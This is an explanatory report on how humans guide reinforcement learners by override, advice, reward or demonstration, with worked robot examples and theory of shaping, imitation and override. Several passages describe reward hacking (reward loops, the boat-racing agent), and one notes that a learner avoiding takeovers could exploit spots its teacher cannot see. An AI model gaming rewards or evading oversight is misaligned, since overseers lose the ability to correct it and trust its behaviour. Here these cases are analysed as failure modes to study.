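# Guiding reinforcement learners by action, advice, reward or demonstration: how the channels compare

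## Four ways a human can guide a learning agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trying actions and receiving a numerical score for the results. It has to discover which actions score well without being shown the right answer. This is often slow, since many tasks give a score only at the end, or one that captures only part of what the designer wanted. It can also be dangerous when the program controls a machine, so people help it learn. Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, trace this idea to Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to teach a machine much like a child. Its most familiar form today is the training of language models on human preferences, which Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, regard as a very limited part of the feedback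 people could give.

The learner, or agent, is the program in training. The teacher is the person who guides it, or a program that stands in for that person (a simulated teacher). Guidance can enter the learning process through four channels: the action the learner executes, the rule it uses to choose actions, the score it receives, and a stock of recorded examples. The channels differ in how much of a person's time they take, how much harm bad guidance does, how easily someone can game them, and how much anyone can find out about the guidance afterwards.

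### States, actions, rewards and values

Take, as an example, a robot that delivers parcels in an office building. Its state, s, is its current situation: where it is, which way it faces and whether it is carrying a parcel. An action, a, is something it can do in that state, such as turning left. Its policy, π, is its rule for choosing actions, which gives each action a probability in each state. After every action, the robot receives a reward, r, which is a number. In this example, the reward is 10 for delivering a parcel and 0 for everything else.

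The learner multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, for every step of delay, so later rewards count for less. The value of a state, V(s), is the total discounted reward the learner can expect from that state on if it follows its policy. The action value, Q(s, a), is the same total for taking action a first and following the policy after that. The learner starts with poor estimates of these values and corrects them a little after each step.

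The robot reaches a junction. It can bump down the stairs on the left and deliver on its third action, or take the corridor on the right and deliver on its fifth. With γ = 0.9, and if the robot takes the best route after the turn, the left turn has an action value of 0.9² × 10 = 8.1 and the right turn 0.9⁴ × 10, or about 6.56. The reward includes no penalty for dents, so a successful learner will take the stairs even though the teacher wants it to avoid them.

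### One junction, four channels

With an action override, which roboticists also call an intervention or takeover, the teacher changes the action the robot executes. The policy picks the left turn toward the stairs, and before the wheels respond the teacher blocks it and steers the robot right. What the learner stores depends on the software in between. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes one scheme in which a program between agent and environment intercepts the bad action and reports a heavy penalty and an unchanged position. The learner then records "junction, left, large loss, still at the junction", and nothing in the record indicates that a person intervened. Other systems record the teacher's right turn instead. Either way, the robot has no experience of what would have happened on the stairs, and it cannot tell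 whether the left turn will still be blocked when the teacher is gone.

Policy advice influences the learner's policy directly. The teacher tells the robot that right is the better turn at this junction, and the robot stores that advice for the junction, often with a weight for how far to trust it. The robot can still turn left, and Najar and Chetouani treat this freedom as the main difference between instructions and demonstrations. The advice identifies the good action, which the robot would otherwise have had to find by trial and error. It does not include the reason, the size of the difference (whether turning left would cause a scratch or a wreck), or any indication that the same holds at the next junction.

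In the reward channel, a person judges something the learner did. For example, the robot turns left, the teacher presses a button, and the robot receives a reward of −1. A score or a right/wrong label is called evaluative feedback, while a judgement that one piece of behaviour is better than another is called a preference. Because a person can't give feedback millions of times, many systems train a reward model, a function that predicts the reward a person would give. In the simple case, the learner stores the state, action, reward and next state ("junction, left, −1, top of the stairs"). This doesn't tell it what it should have done instead. It can guess if there are only two possible turns, but not if it has to choose a continuous steering angle. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2021), in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, point out that human feedback always lags behind the action,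 and that the person may have meant one moment or a whole stretch of behaviour. The learner may therefore also penalise the wrong action. If the robot is already on the second step when the −1 arrives, it may apply the penalty to that step instead of the left turn.

In a demonstration, the teacher drives the route by hand beforehand, and the robot receives a list of state-action pairs such as "junction, right". The list has no entry for left, so the robot cannot tell whether left is dangerous, slow, or merely the way the teacher happened not to go. The list also doesn't cover places the teacher never visited. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) restates the standard worry that a small error takes the copied policy into an unfamiliar state, where it errs more, and the accumulated loss can grow with the square of the task's length.

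### The same word in different channels

It is tempting to sort guidance by what the teacher says. That doesn't work, because the system's designer decides where the message goes.

Suppose the teacher has a single button marked "wrong" and presses it every time the robot turns left. If the designer has made each press a reward of −1, the value of turning left falls from 8.1 to 7.1. Turning right is still worth only 6.56, so the robot keeps using the stairs, which is the correct choice given its rewards. The penalty would have to exceed 1.54 for the robot to turn right. If the designer has instead made each press a label on the action, the label marks left as a bad choice at this junction, however quickly it delivers parcels, and a learner that treats the label as correct turns right.

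Praise can also mislead the robot. Suppose the teacher gives +2 for every right turn. Turning right and then delivering is worth 2 + 6.56 = 8.56. But turning right and backing up forever earns 2 on every second step, which is worth 2 / (1 − 0.81), or about 10.5, so the best policy under this reward never delivers anything. Najar and Chetouani call such loops positive circuits and attribute them to adding reward itself, whatever form the guidance took before the designer turned it into a number. Labelling the right turn as correct avoids the problem because the label adds no reward.

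*Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) used a virtual animal-training task to compare two models of how people reward and punish. In one, the teacher expects the learner to maximise reward; in the other, the teacher expects it to take feedback as a comment on its action. The second model fitted people's behaviour better, both when they judged isolated actions and when they taught a learner over time. If that holds generally, a system that treats every button press as reward will misinterpret feedback from many of its teachers.

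The same button can serve all four channels, depending on what the designer makes "wrong" do. It can also remove the action from the list of permitted moves in that state, which makes it an override. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi argue that removing an action biases what the learner selects without changing its policy, so they disagree with researchers who class such methods as policy guidance. *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025) mentions a use in imitation learning, where the learner copies examples and "wrong" can delete an entry from the recordings before it spoils the training data.

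### Borderline cases

When a teacher takes over, they override the learner and also produce a short demonstration. Luo and colleagues compare two ways of using this takeover. In ordinary interactive imitation, the system stores the state and the teacher's action, and trains the learner to copy that action. In their own method, the learner's last action before the takeover gets a reward of −1, steps without intervention get 0, and the learner learns to avoid being interrupted. They prefer the second with good reason. If a safety driver brakes hard just before a collision, imitation teaches the car to brake hard, when it should learn to stay out of that position. Their method depends on the teacher stepping in at the right moments, and much less on what the teacher does next. Since the same takeover can serve as a demonstration or as a reward signal, anyone comparing results on "interventions"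 has to check which was used.

Rankings can act as reward or as advice. When a teacher compares two whole trips, the comparison is usually used to train a reward model, so it belongs to the reward channel. When the teacher compares two actions in one state ("at this junction, right over left"), the content is the same as that of advice. Najar and Chetouani list rules of the form "if this condition holds, prefer action a to action b" among the kinds of advice, and describe systems that write them into the learner's action values. A workable test is whether the learner passes the judgement back to earlier states. The judgement is acting as reward if it changes the value of the approach to the junction, and as advice if it affects only the junction itself.

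Demonstrations also overlap with preferences. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) treats every kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options, and derives from this that a faultless teacher's demonstration implies a preference for the demonstrated route over every alternative. The inference depends on the teacher being faultless, since one who drove down the corridor out of habit has expressed no such preference.

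Some help fits none of the four categories. In *Teaching is a Process*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) showed 34 lay people videos of two simulated robots at early, middle and late stages of learning, gave them no means of intervening, and asked how they would help. The answers included evaluative feedback, corrective advice and demonstration. People also wanted to give the robot information, such as a map of the dirt and the furniture, and some deliberately held back once it was doing well. A map changes what the learner can perceive or predict but doesn't by itself indicate which action is good, so this report leaves it out of the comparison. Holding back is harder to classify. Luo and colleagues give every step without a takeover a reward of 0 rather than −1, so a teacher who has stopped watching produces the same signal as one who is content.

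### How published classifications divide the field

Surveys of this literature classify it differently because they serve different purposes. Najar and Chetouani classify guidance by the stage of learning it reaches, which can be the reward, the value function, the policy or the final decision. They stress that any form of advice can go to any stage. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, writing for interface designers, use a similar list with exploration in place of the final decision. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, sorts methods by whether they add to the task reward, replace it, redistribute it or leave it unchanged. The purpose is to show where a known guarantee applies. Certain added rewards do not change which policy is best, and only the methods that add to the reward inherit this guarantee directly. Metz and colleagues start from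 the person and use nine dimensions, including what the person intends, whether the feedback is absolute or relative, and how long a stretch of behaviour it covers.

Against the four channels, the schemes line up roughly like this:

| Channel | Najar and Chetouani: stage reached | Arzate Cruz and Igarashi: part changed | Bahrpeyma: effect on task reward | Metz and colleagues: intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
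| Action override | Decision | Exploration | Unchanged | Instruct |
| Policy advice | Policy | Policy | Unchanged | Instruct |
| Reward | Reward or value | Reward function | Added to or replaced | Evaluate |
| Demonstration | Outside the survey | Exploration or value function | No class of its own | Instruct |

The last column shows why intent alone is too coarse a distinction for this comparison. Blocking a turn, recommending another and driving the route by hand are all ways of instructing, but they affect the learner in quite different ways.

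### Four yardsticks

Measuring human effort requires counting both the minutes a person spends and the steps the learner takes in its environment until the learner reaches a performance level fixed in advance. For the robot, that level might be 95 deliveries in 100 without touching the stairs. Counting pieces of guidance instead would be misleading, because a button press takes a second and a demonstration takes as long as the route. The person's minutes should include waiting, since a teacher who has to be ready to block the robot must watch it for the whole shift, even when it behaves well. A channel that takes less of the person's time may leave the learner with more exploring to do, which increases the number of steps.

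Robustness to bad guidance is the performance lost as the guidance gets worse, so measuring it requires degrading the guidance by a known amount. For right/wrong labels, the amount is set by feedback consistency, C, the probability that a label is correct. Every label is right at C = 1, and labels are random at C = 0.5. For choices between options, it is set by the rationality coefficient, β. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* uses a model in which the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(β × its reward). A teacher with β = 0 picks at random, and one with infinite β always picks the best option. If the teacher values one of two options 1 higher than the other, it picks that option about 73% of the time with β = 1 and about 95% with β = 3. The key figure is the value of C or β at which the guided learner starts to do worse than one with no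 teacher.

Neither parameter separates random errors from systematic bias, a distinction Metz and colleagues rightly make. A teacher who mislabels one turn in five at random has C = 0.8. So does a teacher who labels four junctions correctly but always wrongly approves of the stairs at the fifth, provided the robot meets all five equally often. More labels will average out the first teacher's mistakes but reinforce the second's.

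Exploitability is what the learner, or an outsider, can gain by gaming the channel. For the learner, the measure is the gap between its score on the channel and its performance on a separate test of what the teacher wanted. A wide gap is reward hacking. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi cite a boat-racing agent that scored more by hitting targets along the track than it could by heading for the finish. In another channel, a learner trained to avoid takeovers could take advantage of any spot where the teacher can't see it. For an outsider, the measure is how far the learner's behaviour shifts with each forged label, preference or recording.

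Auditability is how much a later inspector can reconstruct about the guidance a learner received. It can be measured by giving an inspector the logs and the trained policy and asking, for a sample of past guidance, who gave each item, when, about which state, and what the learner stored. The score is the share of correct answers. Establishing what an item changed is harder, and properly requires retraining without it to see whether the robot behaves differently. The learner's own memory is a poor source for this information. In the blocking scheme of Abel and colleagues, the learner cannot tell whether a person or a wall stopped it, and *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* describes a method that uses the fact that a correction occurred but ignores its content. Metz and colleagues drew seven qualities of good feedback from a survey of 141 papers, including ease,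 precision and informativeness, but not auditability.

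## Theory of guidance by reward, preference and demonstration

Theorists can answer some questions about guidance without experiments if they make specific assumptions about the teacher. They have worked out which added rewards leave the learner's best policy unchanged, how fast copying errors add up as a task gets longer, and the limit on what human judgements can reveal about what a person wants, however many are collected. These guarantees are exact, but most hold only if the teacher behaves in ways that real people often don't.

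### Adding reward without changing the best policy

Suppose the parcel robot is in a corridor divided into cells, with the delivery desk at one end. A delivery now pays 3 and ends the trip, and γ is still 0.9. To speed up learning, the teacher gives +1 for every step towards the desk and nothing for a step away. From the cell next to the desk, finishing is worth 1 + 3 = 4. But the robot can also step back, step forward again and repeat this for ever. It then earns 1 on every second step, which is worth 0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + …, or 0.9 / (1 − 0.81), about 4.74. Since this is more than 4, the best policy under these rewards is to keep stepping back and forth without delivering the parcel.

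In his lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) quotes Randløv and Alstrøm's 1998 account of a learner on a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of added reward that cannot cause this. The designer gives every state s a number φ(s), called its potential. For each move from s to the next state s', the learner then receives its ordinary reward plus

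F = γφ(s') − φ(s).

Their theorem is that any policy that is best with F is also best without it, and the other way round.

In the corridor, let the potential be minus the distance to the desk, so it is 0 at the desk, −1 in the next cell and −2 in the cell behind that. The last step to the desk now earns an extra 0.9 × 0 − (−1) = 1, just as before. The step away earns an extra 0.9 × (−2) − (−1) = −0.8, and the step back earns 1.1. A round trip is worth −0.8 + 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.19, so pacing forever is worth 0.19 / (1 − 0.81) = 1. Finishing is worth 3 + 1 = 4. The gap between finishing and pacing is still 3, because without guidance they were worth 3 and 0.

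The reason is that the added terms cancel along any route. If the robot passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted sum of everything the designer has added is

[γφ(s₁) − φ(s₀)] + γ[γφ(s₂) − φ(s₁)] + γ²[γφ(s₃) − φ(s₂)] + …

The term γφ(s₁) is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels, as does every later term except the last. The desk, where trips end, needs a potential of 0 so that this last term is zero. On an endless route, discounting shrinks it to zero. Only −φ(s₀) remains, which is 1 for the cell next to the desk, so the guidance adds exactly 1 to the robot's total from that cell, whatever the robot does.

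The new value of every action is Q(s, a) − φ(s). Since φ(s) is the same for all actions in a state, the order of the actions can't change. Klassen proves this from the Bellman equation, which sets the value of an action equal to its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. The identity holds for every policy, so a nearly optimal policy also stays nearly optimal.

Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse, that no other form of added reward comes with this guarantee unless the designer knows more about the environment. The course notes *Reward Shaping* credit Porteus with a similar result in 1975, and Devlin and Kudenko with extending it in 2012 to potentials that change over time. The extension matters for human guidance because a teacher's opinion of a state may well change during training.

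A potential can make the best policy much easier to find without changing which policy is best. If φ(s) equals the true value of each state, the values left for the learner to estimate are all 0. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner given extra rewards based on a potential makes the same updates as one that starts with the potential added to its value estimates. The potential therefore acts as a first guess, which experience then corrects. Even a terrible potential leaves the best policy unchanged, though it can greatly slow learning.

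### Why praise rarely meets the condition

To meet the condition, a teacher who rewards the robot for entering a state has to take back roughly the same amount when it leaves. The teacher also has to score the change in the robot's state and ignore whether the action was a good one. In their grid-world experiments, Ng and colleagues estimated the potential from the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8 because moves succeeded only 80% of the time. A programmer with a map can do this easily, but a person giving rewards with a button does not score the robot this way.

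*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) used this difference to test how people teach. A teacher who expects the learner to collect reward should avoid creating loops that return it to its starting point with a net gain in reward, or remove them once the learner exploits them. Across three sets of experiments, people were instead strongly biased towards commenting on each action, as in the 2015 animal-training study. They taught like the teacher in the corridor example, who says "good" to each step forward and sees no reason to penalize the robot for going back.

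A second problem, described by Knox and Stone (2014) in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, is that people give more positive than negative reward overall. They noticed that earlier researchers had been avoiding the consequences by using a low discount factor, γ, apparently without recognising the pattern. With programmed rewards, γ is rarely below 0.9, but systems trained by people had used values such as 0.7 and 0.75, and Knox and Stone's own TAMER framework used 0, so the learner considered only the immediate reward.

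In the corridor, a short-sighted robot escapes the loop because pacing stops being worthwhile once γ falls below about 0.88. But the robot can then no longer plan. At γ = 0.75, a reward ten steps away counts for less than 6% of its undiscounted value, so the teacher has to comment on nearly every stretch of the route. Knox and Stone found a better solution for some tasks. If the robot goes straight back to work after each delivery, reaching the desk no longer ends the praise. In their studies, this change reduced the problem and sometimes removed it, but the problem returned when the learner updated nearby states more often than distant ones.

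A designer can also ask the teacher to rate places and compute F from the ratings, or treat each press as a label. Ho and colleagues describe a learner that takes the second approach. It keeps a probability for each policy the teacher might have in mind and raises the probability of those that fit the feedback.

### How copying errors grow

Demonstrations avoid the trouble with rewards because the learner doesn't need any. In behaviour cloning, the simplest method, the learner learns to predict the teacher's action in each state, but small errors can compound.

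Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, put numbers on this. Let the task last T steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and let ε be the share of the teacher's states in which the copy picks a different action. Suppose the worst, namely that after its first mistake the robot is lost and pays 1 on every remaining step. A mistake at step t then costs T − t + 1. If mistakes are equally likely at every step, the expected loss is at most

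ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2,

which grows with the square of T. With ε = 0.01, a 10-step task loses about half a step on average and a 20-step task about 2. At T = 100 the exact figure for this lost robot is about 37 steps.

The general bound is larger, T²ε, because the mistakes may all come early. At ε = 0.01 and T = 100, it equals 100, the whole task. Even a copy that is right 99% of the time can fail this badly. For example, a robot that always takes the wrong first turn, but would choose the right action in each of the other 99 states on the teacher's route, has an error rate of exactly 0.01 and never completes a delivery.

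Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), changes where the examples come from. The teacher first demonstrates the task, and the robot trains on the recordings. Then the robot drives, and the teacher labels each state it reaches with the action they would have taken. The robot trains again on all the examples collected so far, and the cycle repeats. The labels have the same content as policy advice, but the robot uses them as recorded examples to copy.

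We can see why this helps by considering runs in which the robot drives the first t of T steps and the teacher drives the rest. With t = 0 the loss is the teacher's own, and with t = T it is the robot's. Raising t by 1 gives the robot one more decision, and then the teacher drives again. The loss can change only if the robot's action differs from the teacher's, and it then rises by at most u, the largest increase that one wrong action can cause when the teacher drives from then on. Robot and teacher disagree with average probability ε, so going from t = 0 to t = T adds at most uTε. With ε = 0.01, T = 100 and u = 1, the added loss is at most 1 step instead of a possible 100.

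How fast the loss grows depends on u. If the teacher can correct a mistake within a few steps, u is small and the loss grows in proportion to T. If a mistake sends the robot down the stairs, u can be as large as T, and the bound goes back to 100. The two ε's also measure different things. For behaviour cloning, ε is the error rate on the teacher's states, while for DAgger it is the error rate on the states the robot itself reaches. Those states may be stranger and harder to get right, so a robot that achieves an error rate of 0.01 on the teacher's states may not achieve it on its own.

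DAgger is also demanding for the teacher. The theorem requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, even with unlimited runs in each round. With T = 100 and u = 1, even one run per round would mean about 10,000 labels from a person who watches the robot go wrong but doesn't touch the controls. Ross and colleagues got good results on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros., but a planning program supplied the labels for Super Mario Bros.

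### The reanalysis, and what labelling is still good for

For more than a decade, the quadratic bound was the standard argument against plain demonstrations. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that much of this apparent disadvantage came from the analysis. The older argument takes an error rate per step and multiplies it over the length of the route. They instead analysed how likely a policy copied from n recorded routes is to depart from the teacher's anywhere on a route.

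Their version of behaviour cloning uses the logarithmic loss, which charges the policy −log p for each recorded action to which it gave probability p. Minimising the total means choosing the policy that makes the complete recordings most likely. For a teacher who always does the same thing in the same state, the expected loss is then at most about

R × log|Π| / n,

where |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from and R is the largest total reward in one run. If reward can come at every step, R equals T and the loss grows linearly. If only success at the end counts, R is fixed and the length drops out altogether. To put it in the robot's terms, if 1 route in 100 contains any departure and each departure ruins all 100 steps, the average loss is 1 step. DAgger's bound gives the same figure with u = 1, and here nobody had to label anything.

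Foster and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the learner's policies, interactive labelling can't do better than this. They tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. The loss didn't grow with the length of the task, though the teacher in both cases was a trained program.

The result requires that the learner's class of policies contain the teacher's and that the same parameters be used at every step. With a separate rule for each step, the quadratic growth returns. It also returns in the worst case if the teacher acts randomly and rewards come at every step. Practitioners meanwhile kept finding that labelling helped. Later papers, some co-written by Foster or Block, explain this by analysing cases where a condition fails.

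One such case is a learner too simple to copy its teacher. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, point out that a teacher's policy can be complicated in ways that don't matter. For example, a teacher may follow an elaborate habit in choosing which side of a pillar to pass, even though both sides are equally good. The habit is hard to represent, but both sides have the same value. Viano and colleagues built an algorithm, OVI, that needs to represent only the teacher's values, and proved that it works with interactive labels. No algorithm can do this in general from recordings alone. In simulations with a teacher network 64 units wide, OVI's advantage was largest when the learner's network was much narrower. The guarantee requires many labels for long tasks, since the number grows with at least the fifth power of the task's length.

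Noise in the teacher's actions makes a much bigger difference. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers a teacher who does the right thing with probability 1 − η at each step and otherwise slips, and a learner that should match the teacher without the slips. With η = 0.05 and a task of T = 100 steps, only about 1 recording in 170 contains no slip. If a slip can't be undone, only those recordings show the last steps done properly, so the number of recordings the learner needs grows exponentially with the task's length. With interactive labelling, the learner reaches those steps itself and asks the teacher there, so the number of rounds it needs grows at most with the square of the length. The noise multiplies that number by only 1/0.95², or about 1.11. These figures assume that the learner knows how the teacher's noise works. The paper drops that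 assumption for a teacher who is consistent apart from the slips, as long as slips aren't too common.

The teacher's information also matters. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation* (2026), a review of imitation in planning problems, compared experts with different information. DAgger brought meaningful gains mainly when the expert knew the future and the learner didn't. The gains were marginal for experts without that foresight, and training time more than doubled with one of them.

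Continuous actions are a harder case because a copied steering angle is always slightly off, so an argument about how often the robot departs from the teacher no longer applies. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that copying errors can then grow exponentially with task length, even in a system that is stable when left alone. The proof concerns the worst case, so it doesn't necessarily contradict Foster and colleagues' result for a walking robot, which also has continuous actions. The paper also reports signs that more expressive policies and more varied recordings can avoid the problem, but it leaves open how much interaction would help.

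It is therefore too simple to say that error grows quadratically with task length when learning from recordings and linearly when learning from interactive labels. Interactive labelling is worth the extra effort when the teacher makes mistakes, knows more than the learner, or behaves in ways the learner can't represent. All three are usually true of a person teaching a robot, so the case for labelling is stronger with human teachers than the 2024 result alone suggests.

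### Choices as evidence about one reward function

A learner can also use demonstrations to work out what the teacher wants, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extend the idea to nearly everything a teacher might do. They treat each piece of guidance as a choice c from a set of options C, and translate each option into a robot trajectory ψ(c). The probability that the teacher picks c is

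P(c) = exp(β × r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β × r(ψ(c'))),

where β is the rationality coefficient, r is the reward the teacher has in mind for a whole trajectory, and the sum runs over all options c' in C. With only two trajectories on offer, the formula becomes

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (r₁ − r₂))).

This pairwise version, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is a common way to turn preferences into a reward model.

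The other kinds of guidance differ only in the options the teacher chooses between. A demonstration is a choice of one route over all the others, and pressing the stop button is a choice to have the robot stay where it is from then on rather than carry on with what it was doing. Jeon and colleagues also treat punishment as a preference for what the teacher had expected over what the robot did.

For example, suppose the robot doesn't know whether its teacher minds dents. If not, a trip by the stairs is worth 2; if so, it is worth −1. A trip by the corridor is worth 1 either way and standing still is worth 0. With β = 1, the model gives these probabilities:

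| What the teacher did | Options | If dents don't matter | If dents matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred the corridor trip to the stairs trip | Corridor, stairs | 27% | 88% |
| Demonstrated the corridor route | Corridor, stairs, standing still | 24% | 67% |
| Stopped the robot on its way to the stairs | Standing still, stairs | 12% | 73% |

All three are more likely if the teacher minds dents. If the robot starts with even odds and treats the three as independent, it can multiply their likelihood ratios to get odds of about 55 to 1 that dents matter. It can use the same learning method for every channel, but the designer has to choose a β for each, and a wrong choice gives some channels too much weight.

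The weak point is the set of options the teacher chose from, which nobody writes down in a demonstration. If the teacher had never heard of the stairs, they were choosing between the corridor and standing still. Under the model they would pick the corridor 73% of the time whether or not they minded dents, so the demonstration carries no information about dents. A robot that assumes they knew about the stairs will still treat it as evidence about dents, at odds of nearly 3 to 1. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge this risk.

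In simulation, a learner chose which kind of feedback to request next by how much it expected to learn from each. In the environments tested, demonstrations were the best choice at first, when the learner knew little, and comparisons were better later for fine-tuning.

### What no amount of evidence settles

A learner can't recover every feature of the teacher's reward from their choices. Adding 5 to the reward of every trajectory leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, since they depend only on differences in reward. Doubling all the rewards and halving β also leaves them unchanged, so the learner can't distinguish a careful teacher with mild preferences from a careless one with strong preferences. Designers usually assume a value for β, and the scale of the learned reward depends on that value.

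Ng and colleagues proved that adding a potential-based term to the reward leaves the best policy unchanged, so a designer can use such a term to add guidance safely. The result is also a further source of ambiguity for a learner trying to infer the reward from a teacher's routes. A teacher with the original reward and one with the altered reward will drive the same routes, so a whole family of rewards fits them equally well.

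*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) catalogues such ambiguities for different kinds of data and points out that an ambiguity matters only for some uses. If the robot just needs the best policy in the building where it learned, it doesn't need to know the potential. The paper also explains that combining kinds of data can help, because each may rule out rewards that the others allow. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives the limits from the assumed link between reward and behaviour, so no algorithm that relies on that link can avoid them. It also covers teachers who discount the future hyperbolically, which many think fits people better than a fixed γ.

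*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* assumes a faultless teacher (infinite β) to find the most each channel can reveal. Each choice then implies an inequality, because the chosen trajectory must be worth at least as much as the rejected one. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as distance, stairs and wet floor, each inequality rules out some of the possible weights. The size of the remaining set measures how much the teacher has left undetermined.

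The ranking of the channels depends on how much feedback the teacher gives. With five pieces of feedback each, demonstrations left the smallest space of possible reward functions, followed by comparisons, corrections and stops, because one demonstration implies many inequalities and each of the others only one. With unlimited feedback, comparisons did best because they can rank any two routes, while demonstrations show only that the best route beats the rest and never rank two bad routes against each other, however many the teacher gives. The proof requires that two such bad routes exist and that the other feedback hasn't already settled their order, which is a mild condition.

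The building limits what even a perfect teacher with unlimited time can teach the robot. If its floors are always dry, no two routes differ in how much wet floor they cross, so no choice between routes can reveal the weight on wet floors. The robot may learn a reward that works perfectly in this building but sends it through a puddle in the next one. The paper proves this limit in general and proposes teaching in several environments chosen for what they reveal. In two simulated worlds, an algorithm that picked the layouts first and the feedback second left little or no loss on 10 layouts the learner had never seen. Spreading the same amount of feedback at random left more loss.

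The random spread also produced an exception to the ranking in a world with lava, where the learner learned more from stops than from comparisons. The simulated teacher pressed stop just before the lava, while two randomly chosen trajectories seldom differed in whether they touched the lava. So the most informative channel depends partly on when someone asks for feedback, and a general ranking is of limited use without that information.

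### What each result assumes about the teacher

The theorem about potentials requires only that the teacher apply the potential consistently to every move, including moves that undo earlier progress. The potential itself can be badly wrong. Ho and colleagues' experiments give good reason to think people won't be this consistent on their own, so in practice the guarantee applies when a designer computes F in software.

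The guarantee for behaviour cloning requires a teacher who always acts the same way in the same state, and whose policy the learner can represent. What counts as the same state depends on the learner's sensors. A person who turns right because they heard someone on the stairs looks random to a robot without a microphone. DAgger assumes that the teacher can name the right action in states they would never have got into, without feeling the machine respond. Its linear bound on error growth also requires a teacher who could recover from the robot's mistakes with little added loss. Sriraman and colleagues allow for slips, but only if the slips follow a fixed pattern, and a person's long-standing habits need not fit one.

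The most fragile assumption is that the teacher never makes mistakes. If each choice is treated as an inequality the reward must satisfy, a single wrong answer can permanently exclude the true reward. With a finite β, a wrong answer makes the true reward less likely but doesn't exclude it. But the noisy-rational model still assumes that mistakes become rarer as the difference between the options grows. No value of β describes a teacher who always wrongly approves of the stairs, because even at β = 0 the model never makes the worse option more likely than the better one.

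## Theory of overriding an agent's actions

An override protects the robot whatever the robot learns from it, if anything. When the teacher steers the robot away from the stairs, it doesn't fall down them. The remaining theoretical questions are how wrong a teacher can be before overrides start to remove good actions, and what the robot learns from overrides, which matters as soon as the teacher leaves or looks away.

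### How accurate the teacher has to be

Abel and colleagues illustrate their blocking scheme with a small grid. The learner receives a reward of 1 at the goal, -200 in a lava cell and 0 in every other cell. When a person blocks a move into lava, the program gives the learner a penalty of at least 200 and makes it choose again until it proposes an action the person allows. The program also stores each blocked move, so in a small world the person can stop watching after the learner has attempted every catastrophic move once.

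Actions that lead into lava are easy to recognise as bad, but most bad actions are merely worse than the alternatives, and a teacher who misjudges them slightly might block the best one. Abel and colleagues prove that a cautious rule prevents this. In a given state, let Q(a) be the true value of action a if the learner acts perfectly afterwards, and let H(a) be the teacher's estimate of that value. If no estimate is off by more than e, the teacher blocks every action whose estimate is more than 2e below the highest estimate.

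If g is the truly best action and b is the one that looks best to the teacher, then Q(b) can't exceed Q(g). The estimate H(g) is at least Q(g) − e, and H(b) is at most Q(b) + e. So H(g) is at most 2e below H(b), and the rule never blocks g.

An action a that the rule allows can't be very bad either:

Q(a) ≥ H(a) − e ≥ H(b) − 3e ≥ H(g) − 3e ≥ Q(g) − 4e.

The first and last steps use the limit on the teacher's error, the second uses the blocking rule, and the third holds because b has the highest estimate.

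Neither number can be made smaller. With e = 1, suppose the best action is worth 6 and the teacher estimates 5, while a bad one is worth 2 and the teacher estimates 3. The estimates differ by 2, so the teacher allows both actions, although their true values differ by 4. A stricter teacher, who blocks every action estimated at more than 1 below the highest estimate, can block the best action. This happens if the best action is worth 6 but estimated at 5, and another is worth 5.9 but estimated at 6.9.

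### Small losses add up

Abel and colleagues also make the stronger claim that the total value of the learner's policy is never more than 4e below the best possible. Their proof doesn't establish this, and the claim is false in general. The 4e bound applies to the value lost by taking one poor action followed by perfect ones, but a learner may choose poorly at every step.

A world with a single state is enough to show it. One action pays 4, the other pays 0, and both lead back to the same state. With e = 1, the teacher may underrate the first by 1 and overrate the second by 1, and will then allow both. A learner that always picks the second loses 4 at every step, which at γ = 0.9 adds up to 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40. In general the loss is at most

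4e × (1 + γ + γ² + …) = 4e / (1 − γ).

This is the worst case, for a learner that never improves. One that keeps learning can still find the best policy, because the best action is always available. But a teacher who wants to limit the loss while it learns needs to be far more accurate than the 4e suggests. If γ = 0.9 and the reward for a delivery is 10, the teacher has to know every value to within 0.025 to keep the total loss below 1.

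The values in the proof also include all later consequences, which a person watching for immediate danger may miss. In Abel and colleagues' example, an overseer can brake a slow car just before an obstacle but must override a fast one well before anything looks wrong.

### Proposed and executed actions

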